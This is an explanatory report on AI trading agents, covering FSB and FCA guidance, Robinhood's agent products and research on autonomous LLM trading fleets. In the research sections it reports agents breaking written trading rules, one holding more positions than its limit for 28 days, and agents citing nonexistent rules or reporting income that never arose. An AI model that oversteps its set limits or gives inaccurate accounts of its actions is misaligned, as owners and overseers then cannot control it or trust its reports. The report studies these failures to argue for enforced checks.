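Detailed rules do not guarantee good controls. Citigroup already had to have effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading, because the UK kept its own version of the EU requirements after leaving the EU. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, the Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under those rules.

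### What the Financial Stability Board wants for AI agents

AI agents could repeat the mistakes made at Knight and Citigroup, because they too can act quickly, repeat an error many times and produce more warnings than anyone reads. Their errors can also be less predictable. A check for duplicates could have caught Power Peg's error, which was the same each time, but it might miss the errors of an agent that makes a different mistake at each step.

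The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the draft guidance *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. The FSB warns that an AI agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. Even if only one step in a thousand goes wrong, a task with 300 steps has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

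The draft suggests that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. For financial transactions, it proposes that one or two people approve any "above a certain value" and that firms record everything the agent does. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. Kill switches could hand control back to people in stages instead of shutting everything down, which would help with half-finished trades.

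The FSB does not say what the value should be. A value applied to each transaction separately would probably have caught none of Knight's 4 million small trades. It would probably also miss a large purchase that an agent split into many small ones, whether to get a better price or to avoid waiting for approval. A firm would therefore have to apply the value to the running total as well.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story, reports that the FSB strengthened the recommendations on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. According to the Greek publication InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should also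 depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Neither report mentions the approval amounts for transactions, so it is unclear whether the FSB kept that proposal as it stood in June.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that an agent's abilities can also change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that has tested an agent's limits may therefore have to test them again after giving it access to another database.

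These practices are not binding. The FSB (2026) said when it presented the draft that they were not meant to create an international standard, but it strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them.

### Do approvals become routine clicks?

The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. The Citigroup trader had two chances to notice the mistake and clicked through both. Reading all 711 messages at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes, so hardly anyone would have done it.

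Most warnings are also harmless, so people learn to dismiss them. If a trader sees 20 soft warnings a day and one in 10,000 concerns a serious error, the trader can dismiss every warning for about two years, on average, before one matters, and by then will find it hard to treat that one differently. The FSB recognises the danger and suggests that firms investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. But if nearly all the recommendations are good, even a careful reviewer will approve most of them unchanged, so the approval rate alone doesn't show who is paying attention.

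A clearer window could have shown the total value of the basket next to the desk's usual order size instead of 711 messages. The system could also have made the trader retype the intended total and rejected the basket if the two figures didn't match. A second approver should check the order against the client's request instead of reading the same confusing window.

Hard blocks don't depend on staff paying attention, but they also stop legitimate trades. Suppose a desk blocks every basket above $1 billion, and a client wants to sell $1.5 billion of shares twice a year. If the price falls by 0.1 per cent while staff resolve the block, each delay costs the client $1.5 million. A $10 billion limit would let these trades through and would still have stopped the Citigroup basket, which was 44 times that limit. The cost to legitimate trading is therefore a weak argument against a hard block on extreme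 orders.

The argument is stronger for smaller errors. If the trader had turned $58 million into $5.8 billion, the $10 billion limit would not have stopped the order. For baskets between $1 billion and $10 billion, the desk could require approval from a second person, who would see only a few such requests a year and have time to examine each one. EU rules similarly let a firm send an order that its limits have blocked, but only as a temporary exception, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

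## How much control do retail investors give to AI agents, and who bears the losses?

Retail investors can now let an AI agent trade for them without approving each order. This gives AI more control than it has at the large banks and hedge funds that reportedly don't let it decide trades by itself. The broker usually restricts the agent to the money in a separate account, and the investor bears the losses.

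An AI trading agent uses a language model to read market information and choose trades, and it can place the orders. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that the broker eToro began letting customers use their own agents in March 2026, and that at least ten brokers and software suppliers had connected agents to live customer accounts by mid-2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US broker Public began allowing trading by agents on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May and the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June.

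### Connecting an outside agent

Robinhood, a US online broker, started with agents that customers bring themselves. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer chooses an AI program such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok and adds a link to Robinhood's trading service. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets AI programs use outside services. The customer then logs in to give permission, opens a separate "Agentic" account and pays money into it.

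The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past trades. If a customer puts $500 in the agent's account and keeps $80,000 in another, the agent can lose only the $500, but the AI company may receive details of all $80,500. Robinhood (2026) warned in its launch announcement that data shared with an AI company leaves Robinhood's security environment and comes under that company's terms.

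Robinhood also decides which actions an agent can take. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools in June. Seven only retrieve information, such as prices and past orders. One simulates an order and returns warnings, one places orders and one cancels them. None moves money out of the account. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell those already in the account. Robinhood added options soon afterwards and announced in July that crypto would come next.

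The last step is approval, and whether an outside agent asks for it depends largely on the customer's instructions. Robinhood said at launch that agents would show customers an order first "when appropriate", but a customer can also tell the agent to trade without asking. If the customer writes "check with me before anything big", the agent has to decide whether a $300 order counts as big. A check in the broker's own software would be safer, because it would still work if the agent misunderstood the customer. Professional firms keep their order limits outside the trading model for the same reason.

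### Robinhood's own agents

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which it described as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Customers set up an agent inside the Robinhood app by naming it, opening a dedicated account and choosing a model from one of several AI companies. They must approve every trade unless they switch this setting off, which they can do at any time.

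Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that can run all night. If the customer has to approve trades, one that the agent finds at three in the morning must wait until the customer wakes up, and by then the price may have moved. Anyone who wants overnight trading therefore has a good reason to switch approval off.

A broker can also require the customer's approval. Robinhood requires customers using its Cortex assistant to check a pre-filled order and tap a button before any transaction goes through.

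Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the new agent before release, gives more detail on how it works without approval. Customers' terms may differ. In the test, an automated task could run up to once a minute and, with approval off, could keep trading until the employee paused or deleted it. Pausing stopped new orders but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

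A small misunderstanding can be expensive at that pace. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by at least 2 per cent in a day. If the share falls 3 per cent in the first minute and stays there, an agent that checks every minute without accounting for its earlier purchases would place 390 orders in a normal US trading day, worth $39,000. It would spend a $1,000 balance in ten minutes. Knight's Power Peg failed similarly when it kept buying for customers whose orders were already complete.

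### What the limits cover

Brokers differ most clearly in how they treat borrowed money. If a customer has enabled margin (money borrowed from the broker) for an account, Public lets its agents use it by default.

| | Approval of each order | Spending limit | Borrowed money | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | Depends on the customer's instructions | Money in the separate account | No rule in the overview | Customer disconnects the agent |
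| Robinhood Agents | On by default, customer can switch it off | Money in the separate account, plus the customer's own limits | Possible under the employee test terms | Under the test terms, stops new orders only |
| Public's Agents | Agent orders when the customer's conditions are met | Available buying power | Used by default if enabled, customer can switch it off | An inactive agent makes no new attempts |

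Other brokers limit agents in similar ways. According to Chmiel, eToro's agents trade in sub-accounts with a set budget, and the crypto exchange Bybit separates agents' trading from the customer's main balance. ThinkMarkets' agent can place trades but can't access client funds. Moomoo's tool turns plain-English instructions into orders in five markets.

A separate account caps the customer's loss only if the agent can't borrow. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it, and

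loss as a share of own money = leverage × fall in price.

If the customer has $1,000 and the agent borrows another $1,000 to buy shares, leverage is 2. A 30 per cent fall in the share price costs the customer $600, or 60 per cent of their own money. After a 60 per cent fall, they have lost everything and owe the broker $200 plus interest. The broker would normally sell the shares first, but it may not be able to if the price drops sharply overnight. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can also lose more than the original investment.

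A spending limit also doesn't restrict how often the agent trades. Suppose an agent invests $1,000 and sells everything 20 times a day, and each purchase and sale together cost 5 basis points (0.05 per cent). Trading then costs about 1 per cent of the account a day. After 20 trading days, the customer has lost about $180 even if the share price hasn't changed, and the agent has never exceeded its budget. A limit on the number of trades a day would prevent this.

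### How many people use agents?

By the end of September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, according to Robinhood. Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* reports that the broker had 28.7 million customers with funded accounts in the third quarter, so about one in 190 had an agent account. Customers opened all of these accounts before Robinhood announced its in-app agents, which are aimed at people with no experience of AI and may attract a different kind of customer.

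Sign-ups seem to have slowed after the launch. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts in early July, or roughly 12,000 sign-ups a week since late May. Over the next 12 weeks, they averaged closer to 7,000 a week.

Robinhood also said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, which is about 200 times per customer with an agent account. This isn't a count of trades. An agent that checks one share price every two minutes during the trading day would use a tool 195 times without buying anything.

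Moomoo has estimated that agents could account for 20 per cent of its trading volume by year-end. This is a forecast by a company that sells agent trading, and even if it proves right, most customers may not use agents. If 1 per cent of customers had agents that each traded 25 times as much as an ordinary customer, those agents would produce

25 ÷ (25 + 99) ≈ 20 per cent of the volume.

There appear to be no public figures on how many customers switch approval off. If 5 per cent of Robinhood's 150,000 agent users had done so, that would be 7,500 people, and if half had, it would be 75,000. Brokers also don't seem to publish how agent accounts perform. Such figures would have to include closed accounts, since people tend to close accounts that lose money. They would also have to compare returns with a simple alternative such as an index fund, because an agent that gains 8 per cent in a year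 when the market gains 12 leaves its owner worse off than the fund would have.

### A $250,000 tip

In the best-known error by an AI agent handling money, the agent sent crypto tokens worth about $250,000 instead of a small tip. It was not trading through any of the brokers described above, but the case is relevant because the agent could send the tokens without anyone's approval, and the owner of a crypto wallet normally can't reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

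The $250,000 is a nominal value, the number of tokens multiplied by the market price. A recipient who sells that many tokens at once gets less, because each sale pushes the price down. Many small tokens trade against a shared pool of tokens and dollars, and a common pricing rule, ignoring fees, gives the seller

proceeds = dollars in the pool × tokens sold ÷ (tokens in the pool + tokens sold).

Suppose the recipient has a million tokens with a market price of 25 cents, and the pool holds 200,000 tokens and $50,000. Selling all the tokens would bring in

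$50,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ $41,700,

or about a sixth of the nominal value. These numbers are invented, but the same applies to the sender, who couldn't have sold the tokens for their full nominal value either. News reports that give only the nominal value can therefore greatly overstate both the gain and the loss.

A limit on each transfer would have prevented most of the damage, whatever caused the mistake. Keeping only a small amount in the agent's wallet, as the brokers' separate accounts allow, would have done the same. Withholding a tool is a stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to use it. None of Robinhood's original ten tools could send money to anyone, so an agent limited to them could not have made this kind of error.

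### Who pays for a mistake?

Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear any losses from their AI agents' trades. Its product page for agents, *Put institutional power to work*, includes the condition "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood adds that it isn't responsible for losses from an agent's decisions and does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

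Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a company's shares, and the agent misreads this and buys $1,000. The price then falls 20 per cent, so the customer loses $200 instead of $20. Under these terms, the customer bears the extra $180 loss even though the agent's mistake caused it. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes, but it doesn't promise a refund.

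Such terms don't cancel a broker's legal duties. US brokers have to seek the best reasonably available price for a customer's order. If the agent orders ten shares and a fault at the broker turns this into 100, the broker could hardly rely on a clause about agents' decisions, because the agent made no mistake. The market access rule described earlier also requires brokers with exchange access to block apparent duplicates and orders above preset limits. On its face, this would cover agents' orders too. But these limits don't stop a $1,000 order that the customer can afford but didn't want.

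Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a US broker that recommends a trade to a retail investor must act in that investor's best interest. Investment advisers owe their clients broader duties. If an outside agent chooses the trade, the broker can argue that it only carried out an order and recommended nothing. The AI company can argue that it supplies general-purpose software and is neither a broker nor an adviser. The customer might sue the AI company for a faulty product or breach of contract, but suing over $180 makes little sense.

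The broker's argument is weaker for its own in-app agents. Robinhood offers the choice of models, provides the agent's tools and interface, and sells extra data for it to use. In its terms for the employee test, Robinhood called the agent a "first-party experience" running on another company's language model, but said that the agent is not an investment adviser and that Robinhood does not endorse its output. A customer who asks in Robinhood's app for a good share to buy could reasonably take the answer as Robinhood's recommendation, and regulators could treat it as one despite the terms.

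### Regulators and lawmakers

In the UK, the FCA intends to rely mostly on its existing rules. On 6 July 2026 it published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills. Chmiel reports that Mills considers two existing sets of rules a suitable basis: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable. Mills also warned that people who delegate to agents may stop challenging their decisions, and that responsibility becomes harder to trace as systems act on their own. The FCA's board said it would consider his recommendations.

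These rules apply to regulated firms, so they may not protect someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot what to buy. Chmiel reports that roughly nine million UK adults ask AI apps about money, but that only about 40 per cent of them know how they are protected. A customer of a regulated broker may also wrongly assume that the broker's obligations cover an outside agent connected to the account.

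Seven Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June and asked for answers by 31 July. Finder reports that they objected to brokers treating agents as third-party tools, because this could let brokers avoid the usual investor protections. They also asked whether AI developers could be held accountable, and worried that many agents might make the same trades at once.

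The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, which covered brokers and advisers whose software steers customers towards whatever earns the firm more. The SEC withdrew that proposal in 2025. Robinhood has an obvious conflict of this kind, because about 61 per cent of its net revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customers' transactions. An agent that trades 20 times a day can benefit the broker even if it harms the customer. There is no evidence that Robinhood designs its agents to trade too much, but customers would find it hard to tell if it did.

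### Access or stricter duties?

The case for these products is that they give private investors help that only professionals used to have. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, speaks of "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Someone with a full-time job can't watch prices all day, but an agent can, and it can keep following a plan when a falling market might make a person panic. It can also check whether a portfolio depends too heavily on one industry, which many investors never do.

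Most uses of an AI agent don't require investors to switch approval off. Suppose an investor wants 80 per cent of a $10,000 portfolio in one fund and 20 per cent in another, and price changes have shifted the split to 70 and 30. The agent can propose moving $1,000 from the second fund to the first, and the investor can approve the trade with a tap. This might happen a few times a year, and a delay of several hours hardly matters. Approval is an obstacle only for fast trading, where private investors compete with professional firms that have quicker systems and better data.

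Cost also reduces the benefit for small accounts. Most of the extra data services that Robinhood plans to sell for its agents cost between $5 and $10 a month, and one costs $30. To cover a $10 monthly subscription, an agent has to earn an extra $120 a year, which is 12 per cent of a $1,000 account but 0.12 per cent of a $100,000 account.

Supporters of stricter duties can point out that brokers are better placed than customers to prevent errors. A broker can test how a language model interprets thousands of different instructions, which a customer can't do, and can build limits into its own software. If the broker had to pay when an agent clearly misread an instruction, it would have a strong reason to do both.

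But it can be hard to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or the customer regrets giving it. Someone who tells an agent to "buy when it looks cheap" has an incentive to claim that it misunderstood if the price keeps falling, but not if the price rises. A broker that had to refund such losses might stop offering agents or charge all its customers more.

A narrower set of duties would avoid most of these disputes. Regulators could require brokers to leave borrowing off unless the customer asks for it, and to let customers set limits, which no agent can override, on daily losses and the number of trades. They could also make brokers pay for orders that break those limits. A broken limit is much easier to prove than a misunderstanding. Finally, they could require brokers to publish how many customers let agents trade without approval and how those accounts perform compared with the rest,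 since brokers can work out both from their own records.

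## How do AI agents trade when nobody approves each order?

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest published records of AI agents that trade without a person approving each order. Most accounts in the study lost money, and the settings and software around the language model shaped the trades more than the model's own reasoning did. The researchers work at DX Research Group, which built and ran both agent fleets in the study.

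### The two fleets

In DX Terminal Pro, AI agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. Owners put money into 3,505 accounts, each with one agent. The agent could exchange ether (ETH), a major cryptocurrency, for any of 12 "memecoins", tokens that aren't backed by a business and whose prices depend mostly on attention. Owners chose the settings and wrote a strategy. They could also pause the agent, withdraw unspent ETH or close the account. They couldn't choose to approve each trade, as Robinhood's customers can.

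16.2 per cent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49 per cent of its starting value. Together, the owners withdrew 92 per cent of the ETH they had deposited, which suggests that some accounts did far better than the median.

Fees probably explain part of the losses. Every exchange cost 2.3 per cent, so buying a token and selling it again at the same price left

0.977 × 0.977 ≈ 0.955

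of the money. An agent that did this 15 times with its whole balance would lose half of it without any change in prices. The fleet made about 300,000 blockchain transactions, or 86 per account, though many used only part of the balance.

DXAP, the group's later fleet, started in June 2026. Its agents trade perpetual contracts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. A perpetual contract follows the price of an asset, has no end date and lets the trader use leverage. Most DXAP agents do paper trading, which means that they trade simulated money ($10,000 each) at real market prices. A few users have also put in real money. In mid-August, Barton and colleagues compared the agents with retail traders on the same exchange:

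| | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts ahead over a week | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median time a position stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The retail sample comes from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. The paper also gives the sample's size as 1,961 traders in one place and 4,828 accounts in another. The agents bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders did, so one week of falling prices would hurt them more. But over the seven weeks from 8 June to 26 July, the fleet lost $217,000 at a uniform fee rate, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees.

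### One turn, from data to order

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Terminal Pro agent reached a decision. The software ran each agent 12 to 15 times an hour. Each time, it collected market data, the account's holdings, the agent's recent actions, and the owner's settings and strategy, and put them in a prompt, the text that the model reads.

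The model, Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to answer with one action: buy, sell or observe. Separate software then checked that the token was one of the twelve, that the account had enough money and that the trade didn't exceed the owner's maximum size. If the order passed, the account's program on the blockchain exchanged the tokens, and the new balance appeared in the next prompt.

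Suppose an account holds 1 ETH, its owner has capped each trade at 50 per cent of the balance, and the prompt shows that a token has risen 20 per cent in an hour. If the model orders 0.6 ETH worth of the token, the check rejects the order. If it orders 0.4 ETH worth, the trade goes through, costs about 0.009 ETH in fees and can't be reversed. The agent looks at the account again four or five minutes later.

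Most trading agents in the research literature work in a similar loop, according to *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026).

The cap in the example is a hard limit, like the pre-trade limits at professional firms. Other controls only changed the prompt. In Terminal Pro, owners set five sliders, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification, and the software turned each setting into written guidance, which the model mostly followed. Agents spent about 2 per cent of their available ETH on a trade at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95 per cent at the highest.

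Small changes in the prompt's wording had effects that an owner could hardly foresee. In tests before the launch, the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of the model's explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. At one stage, fees were the main reason for about a third of the decisions not to trade. In another version, the model treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target, and some agents kept trading to bring a holding back to a third of the account.

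An owner's settings and written strategy can also contradict each other, and the two fleets handled this in opposite ways. Terminal Pro agents on the lowest activity setting still traded rarely when the strategy called for more trading, in 3.95 per cent of turns compared with 1.51 per cent otherwise. In DXAP, the written strategy routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider, so an agent could trade constantly even if its owner had set the slider low.

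In Terminal Pro, owners who told the agent specifically when to sell or when to change a setting made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked it to "outperform" or pick winners. This was not an experiment, and owners who write precise instructions may also know more about trading.

### What the agents see and what they buy

A DXAP agent can trade about 100 assets, but its market summary lists only nine: the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most traded. Agents opened 46.5 per cent of their new positions in these nine, compared with the 8.9 per cent expected if they chose at random.

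The agents might have looked for large price movements even without the list, so Barton and colleagues tested its influence by comparing assets on either side of the cut-off. The third-largest and fourth-largest gainers are usually much alike, but only the third appears in the summary. Agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth. The developer who decided to show three gainers instead of four thus influenced what the whole fleet bought, although no owner had chosen this and no strategy mentioned it.

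When many agents receive the same data, they may act alike. On 1 March, 1,544 of Terminal Pro's 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate with one another, but they all used the same model and market data, and each purchase increased the trading volume and price momentum in the data the other agents received next. The researchers could not separate these causes from ordinary speculation, in which people also rush to buy whatever is rising.

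### Why fixed leverage matters

DXAP agents used about the same leverage for stable assets as for volatile ones. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by volatility, measured as the standard deviation of the asset's hourly returns over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5 in every group. Leverage depended largely on the owner's settings, and each step up the risk slider added about 0.4.

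If losses use up nearly all of the trader's own money behind a leveraged position, the exchange closes the position by force, which traders call liquidation. For a bet on a rising price, and ignoring fees, this happens after a fall of roughly

fall to liquidation = 1 ÷ leverage − maintenance margin.

The maintenance margin is the money that the trader must still have left, here as a share of the position's opening value. DXAP's simulator sets it at 0.4 per cent, so the fall is

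1 ÷ 5 − 0.004 = 0.196, or 19.6 per cent.

Whether such a fall is likely depends on volatility. If price changes in different hours are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation over a day is √24 ≈ 4.9 times the hourly one. For the calmest group, with an hourly volatility of 30.8 basis points,

30.8 × 4.9 ≈ 151 basis points, or 1.51 per cent a day, and 19.6 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 13.

Liquidation is therefore about 13 daily standard deviations away. For the wildest group it is only 2.3 away:

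| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Daily standard deviations to liquidation | Positions liquidated | Median result (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 13.0 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| Second | 49.2 | 8.1 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| Third | 70.3 | 5.7 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| Fourth | 93.9 | 4.3 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| Fifth | 121.8 | 3.3 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 175.2 | 2.3 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

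These distances help compare the groups, but they don't predict how often liquidation happens. If returns followed a bell curve, a fall of 13 standard deviations would almost never happen, yet 0.7 per cent of the calmest positions ended in liquidation. Real prices jump more often than a bell curve implies, a calm day can come before a volatile one, and some positions had more leverage than the median. The liquidation rate also stops rising after the third group, so volatility is not the only cause.

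The danger would be greater on a real exchange. Barton and colleagues estimate that their simulator liquidates positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would. With a maintenance margin of 5 per cent, for example, a 15 per cent fall would trigger liquidation, which is only 1.7 daily standard deviations for the most volatile group.

An agent could instead adjust its leverage to the asset. To keep liquidation five daily standard deviations away, it would need

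leverage = 1 ÷ (5 × daily standard deviation + maintenance margin).

With the simulator's margin, this gives a leverage of 12.6 for the least volatile group of assets and 2.3 for the most volatile. By this standard, the agents' usual leverage of 5 was cautious for the least volatile assets and more than double what it should have been for the most volatile.

Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62 per cent) involved agents that followed price trends and had the frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11 per cent of the positions. Roughly 18 per cent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 per cent of all others. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting ended in liquidation.

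Owners chose these settings themselves, so part of the difference may reflect people who wanted more risk in other ways too. Whatever the cause, an operator could identify these accounts before their agents placed any orders. This would be worthwhile because liquidations made up only 3.2 per cent of positions but 74 per cent of the fleet's gross losses.

### Instructions and mechanisms

Telling agents to consider the risk of liquidation did little to reduce it. DXAP's developers wrote prompts that required the model to state how far the price was from liquidation before it opened a position. Agents did so in only 45 per cent of cases, and still chose positions of the same size. When they had stated the distance, 5.8 per cent of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 per cent when they had not. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, because agents seem to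 have made it more often when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

A model can break written rules even when it understands them. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade stocks and cryptocurrency with simulated money for about 30 days. In one version of the test, the prompt contained rules that the agent had to obey, but no software blocked orders that broke them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the check on these rules only 68 per cent of the time. It still gained 5.7 per cent, so an owner who looked only at the balance would have seen no sign of a problem.

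In DXAP, automatic orders worked better than the agents' own exits. When an agent opens a position, the software can attach a stop order, which closes the position after a 2 per cent loss, and a target order, which closes it after a 4 per cent gain. These orders improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position, with a plausible range of about 21 to 57. Roughly 60 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. At a leverage of 5, closing after a 2 per cent loss costs the owner 10 per cent of the money behind the position, while a liquidation costs nearly all of it.

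Even so, the fleet would not have made money. The researchers tested 16 exit rules, and the best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position. Simple arithmetic shows why stops and targets can't create a profit by themselves. An agent that gains 4 per cent or loses 2 per cent breaks even, before fees, if it wins one trade in three. A price that moves at random reaches the target before the stop exactly one time in three:

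2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/3.

An agent that picks assets no better than chance therefore breaks even before fees and loses money after them.

A fixed 2 per cent stop also does not adjust for volatility. It is 6.5 hourly standard deviations away for the least volatile group but only 1.1 for the most volatile, where ordinary price movements will often trigger it. But widening the stop for volatile assets worsened the average result in the most volatile quarter of positions by about 69 basis points, perhaps because each loss was then larger.

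Safeguards can also fail. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions had no protective orders. The software opened each position first, then hit a limit on the number of protective orders and did not try again. Barton and colleagues consider the most valuable change they could make to be sending the position and its protection together, so that the exchange accepts either both or neither.

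Hygentra AI, a company that sells agent trading, had a similar failure. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 positions that four of its agents closed between February and August, 18 per cent of them with real orders. The model chose each stop, and separate software carried it out. This kept 97.5 per cent of the gross losses within the stops. But a configuration change switched the stops off from 13 to 25 August, when Bitcoin had two of its largest daily rises of the year up to then.

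For 28 days, one of the four agents also held more than its limit of five open positions. It was the most profitable of the four, so its returns would not have alerted anyone to the breach. Naja and colleagues found it by counting positions in the log.

Hygentra's results also suggest that discipline is not enough to make a profit. The least successful agent would have lost money even if every stop had worked perfectly. Across all four agents, the average gain was 0.05 per cent per trade after an assumed fee of 0.09 per cent. That figure excludes funding, the regular payments between holders of perpetual contracts, and slightly higher costs could turn the gain into a loss.

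Academic designs often lack a stop or position limit enforced outside the model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the published code of seven trading agents and found none that had either. Agents are also vulnerable to manipulated inputs, such as false news reports.

### Do other tests agree?

DX Research Group builds trading agents, so it had an interest in the results as well as good access to its own data. It has retracted three earlier findings, including one that came from a timestamp error. DXAP's simulator fills every order at the current market price and leaves out funding, so real trading would probably have cost more. Other tests can show whether the losses are specific to this group's agents.

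The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which the company nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid. In the first season, which ended in November 2025, two models made a profit and four lost money. If every model had an even chance of making a profit, two or fewer would do so about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence about their skill. Barton and colleagues note that the contest publishes profits and losses but not what the software around each model did.

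Stock trading has produced a more mixed picture. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, let several models trade US shares and funds every hour for seven weeks from November 2025, each with $10,000 of simulated money:

| | Return over seven weeks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +14.2% |
| S&P 500 index fund | about +4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.7% |
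| GPT-5 | −1.0% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results to models that follow the market consensus and lose track of their own reasoning. That is a lot to conclude from one account per model. A portfolio of a few shares might have an annual volatility of 30 per cent, which over seven weeks is

30 × √(7 ÷ 52) ≈ 11 per cent.

DeepSeek's lead over the index was 9.9 percentage points, which is less than one standard deviation by this estimate, so a lucky choice of shares could produce it.

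Rankings by return are unstable even within a single test. In the version of *LIVEMACE* that gave agents a large set of tools, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the daily ranking of returns, while the ranking of how well they used the tools did not change. Grok 4.20 had the highest return but was the worst at using its tools.

Options give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price until a certain date. They are harder to trade because they can lose all their value within hours. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on options. Despite its name, the test replayed market data from 2025. Models trained on later data might already have learned some of what happened, which would tend to inflate their results.

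Every model's median result was still a loss, both on options that expired the same day and on options held around a company's earnings announcement. Three models made a small average profit on the same-day options, but it disappeared once Luo and colleagues assumed realistic trading costs. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested complete trading agents, only 47 explicitly stated trading costs.

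The models were more useful for reducing risk. When they bought options to protect a holding of shares, seven of the eight reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value, although all eight earned less than the shares would have earned alone, as is normal with insurance. The models also depended heavily on basic information such as the account's current holdings. When Luo and colleagues removed these from the prompts of three models in the same-day test, the average largest fall rose from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that software outside the model should check every order before it goes out.

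A better model may not improve an agent's trading much. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test on stocks and cryptocurrency, found that results varied more with the agent's design than with its model. DX Research Group gave three leading models the same 416 situations saved from DXAP and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running all 416 situations cost $8.25 with the Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. Because the test replayed saved situations, it can't show which model would earn more in a live market, but it gives an owner little reason to expect a more expensive model to fix a badly designed agent.

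### Can an owner trust the agent's explanation?

An owner who doesn't approve orders can still review them afterwards, but the agent's own explanations are often unreliable. In tests before Terminal Pro's launch, the model cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57 per cent of its decisions to sell. The developers cut this to 3 per cent by removing legal-sounding language and telling the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents.

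Memory causes similar problems. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and still cited the deleted text three weeks later. Other agents reported income from funding payments, which the simulator never makes. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate profits only from completed orders, not from the agents' reports.

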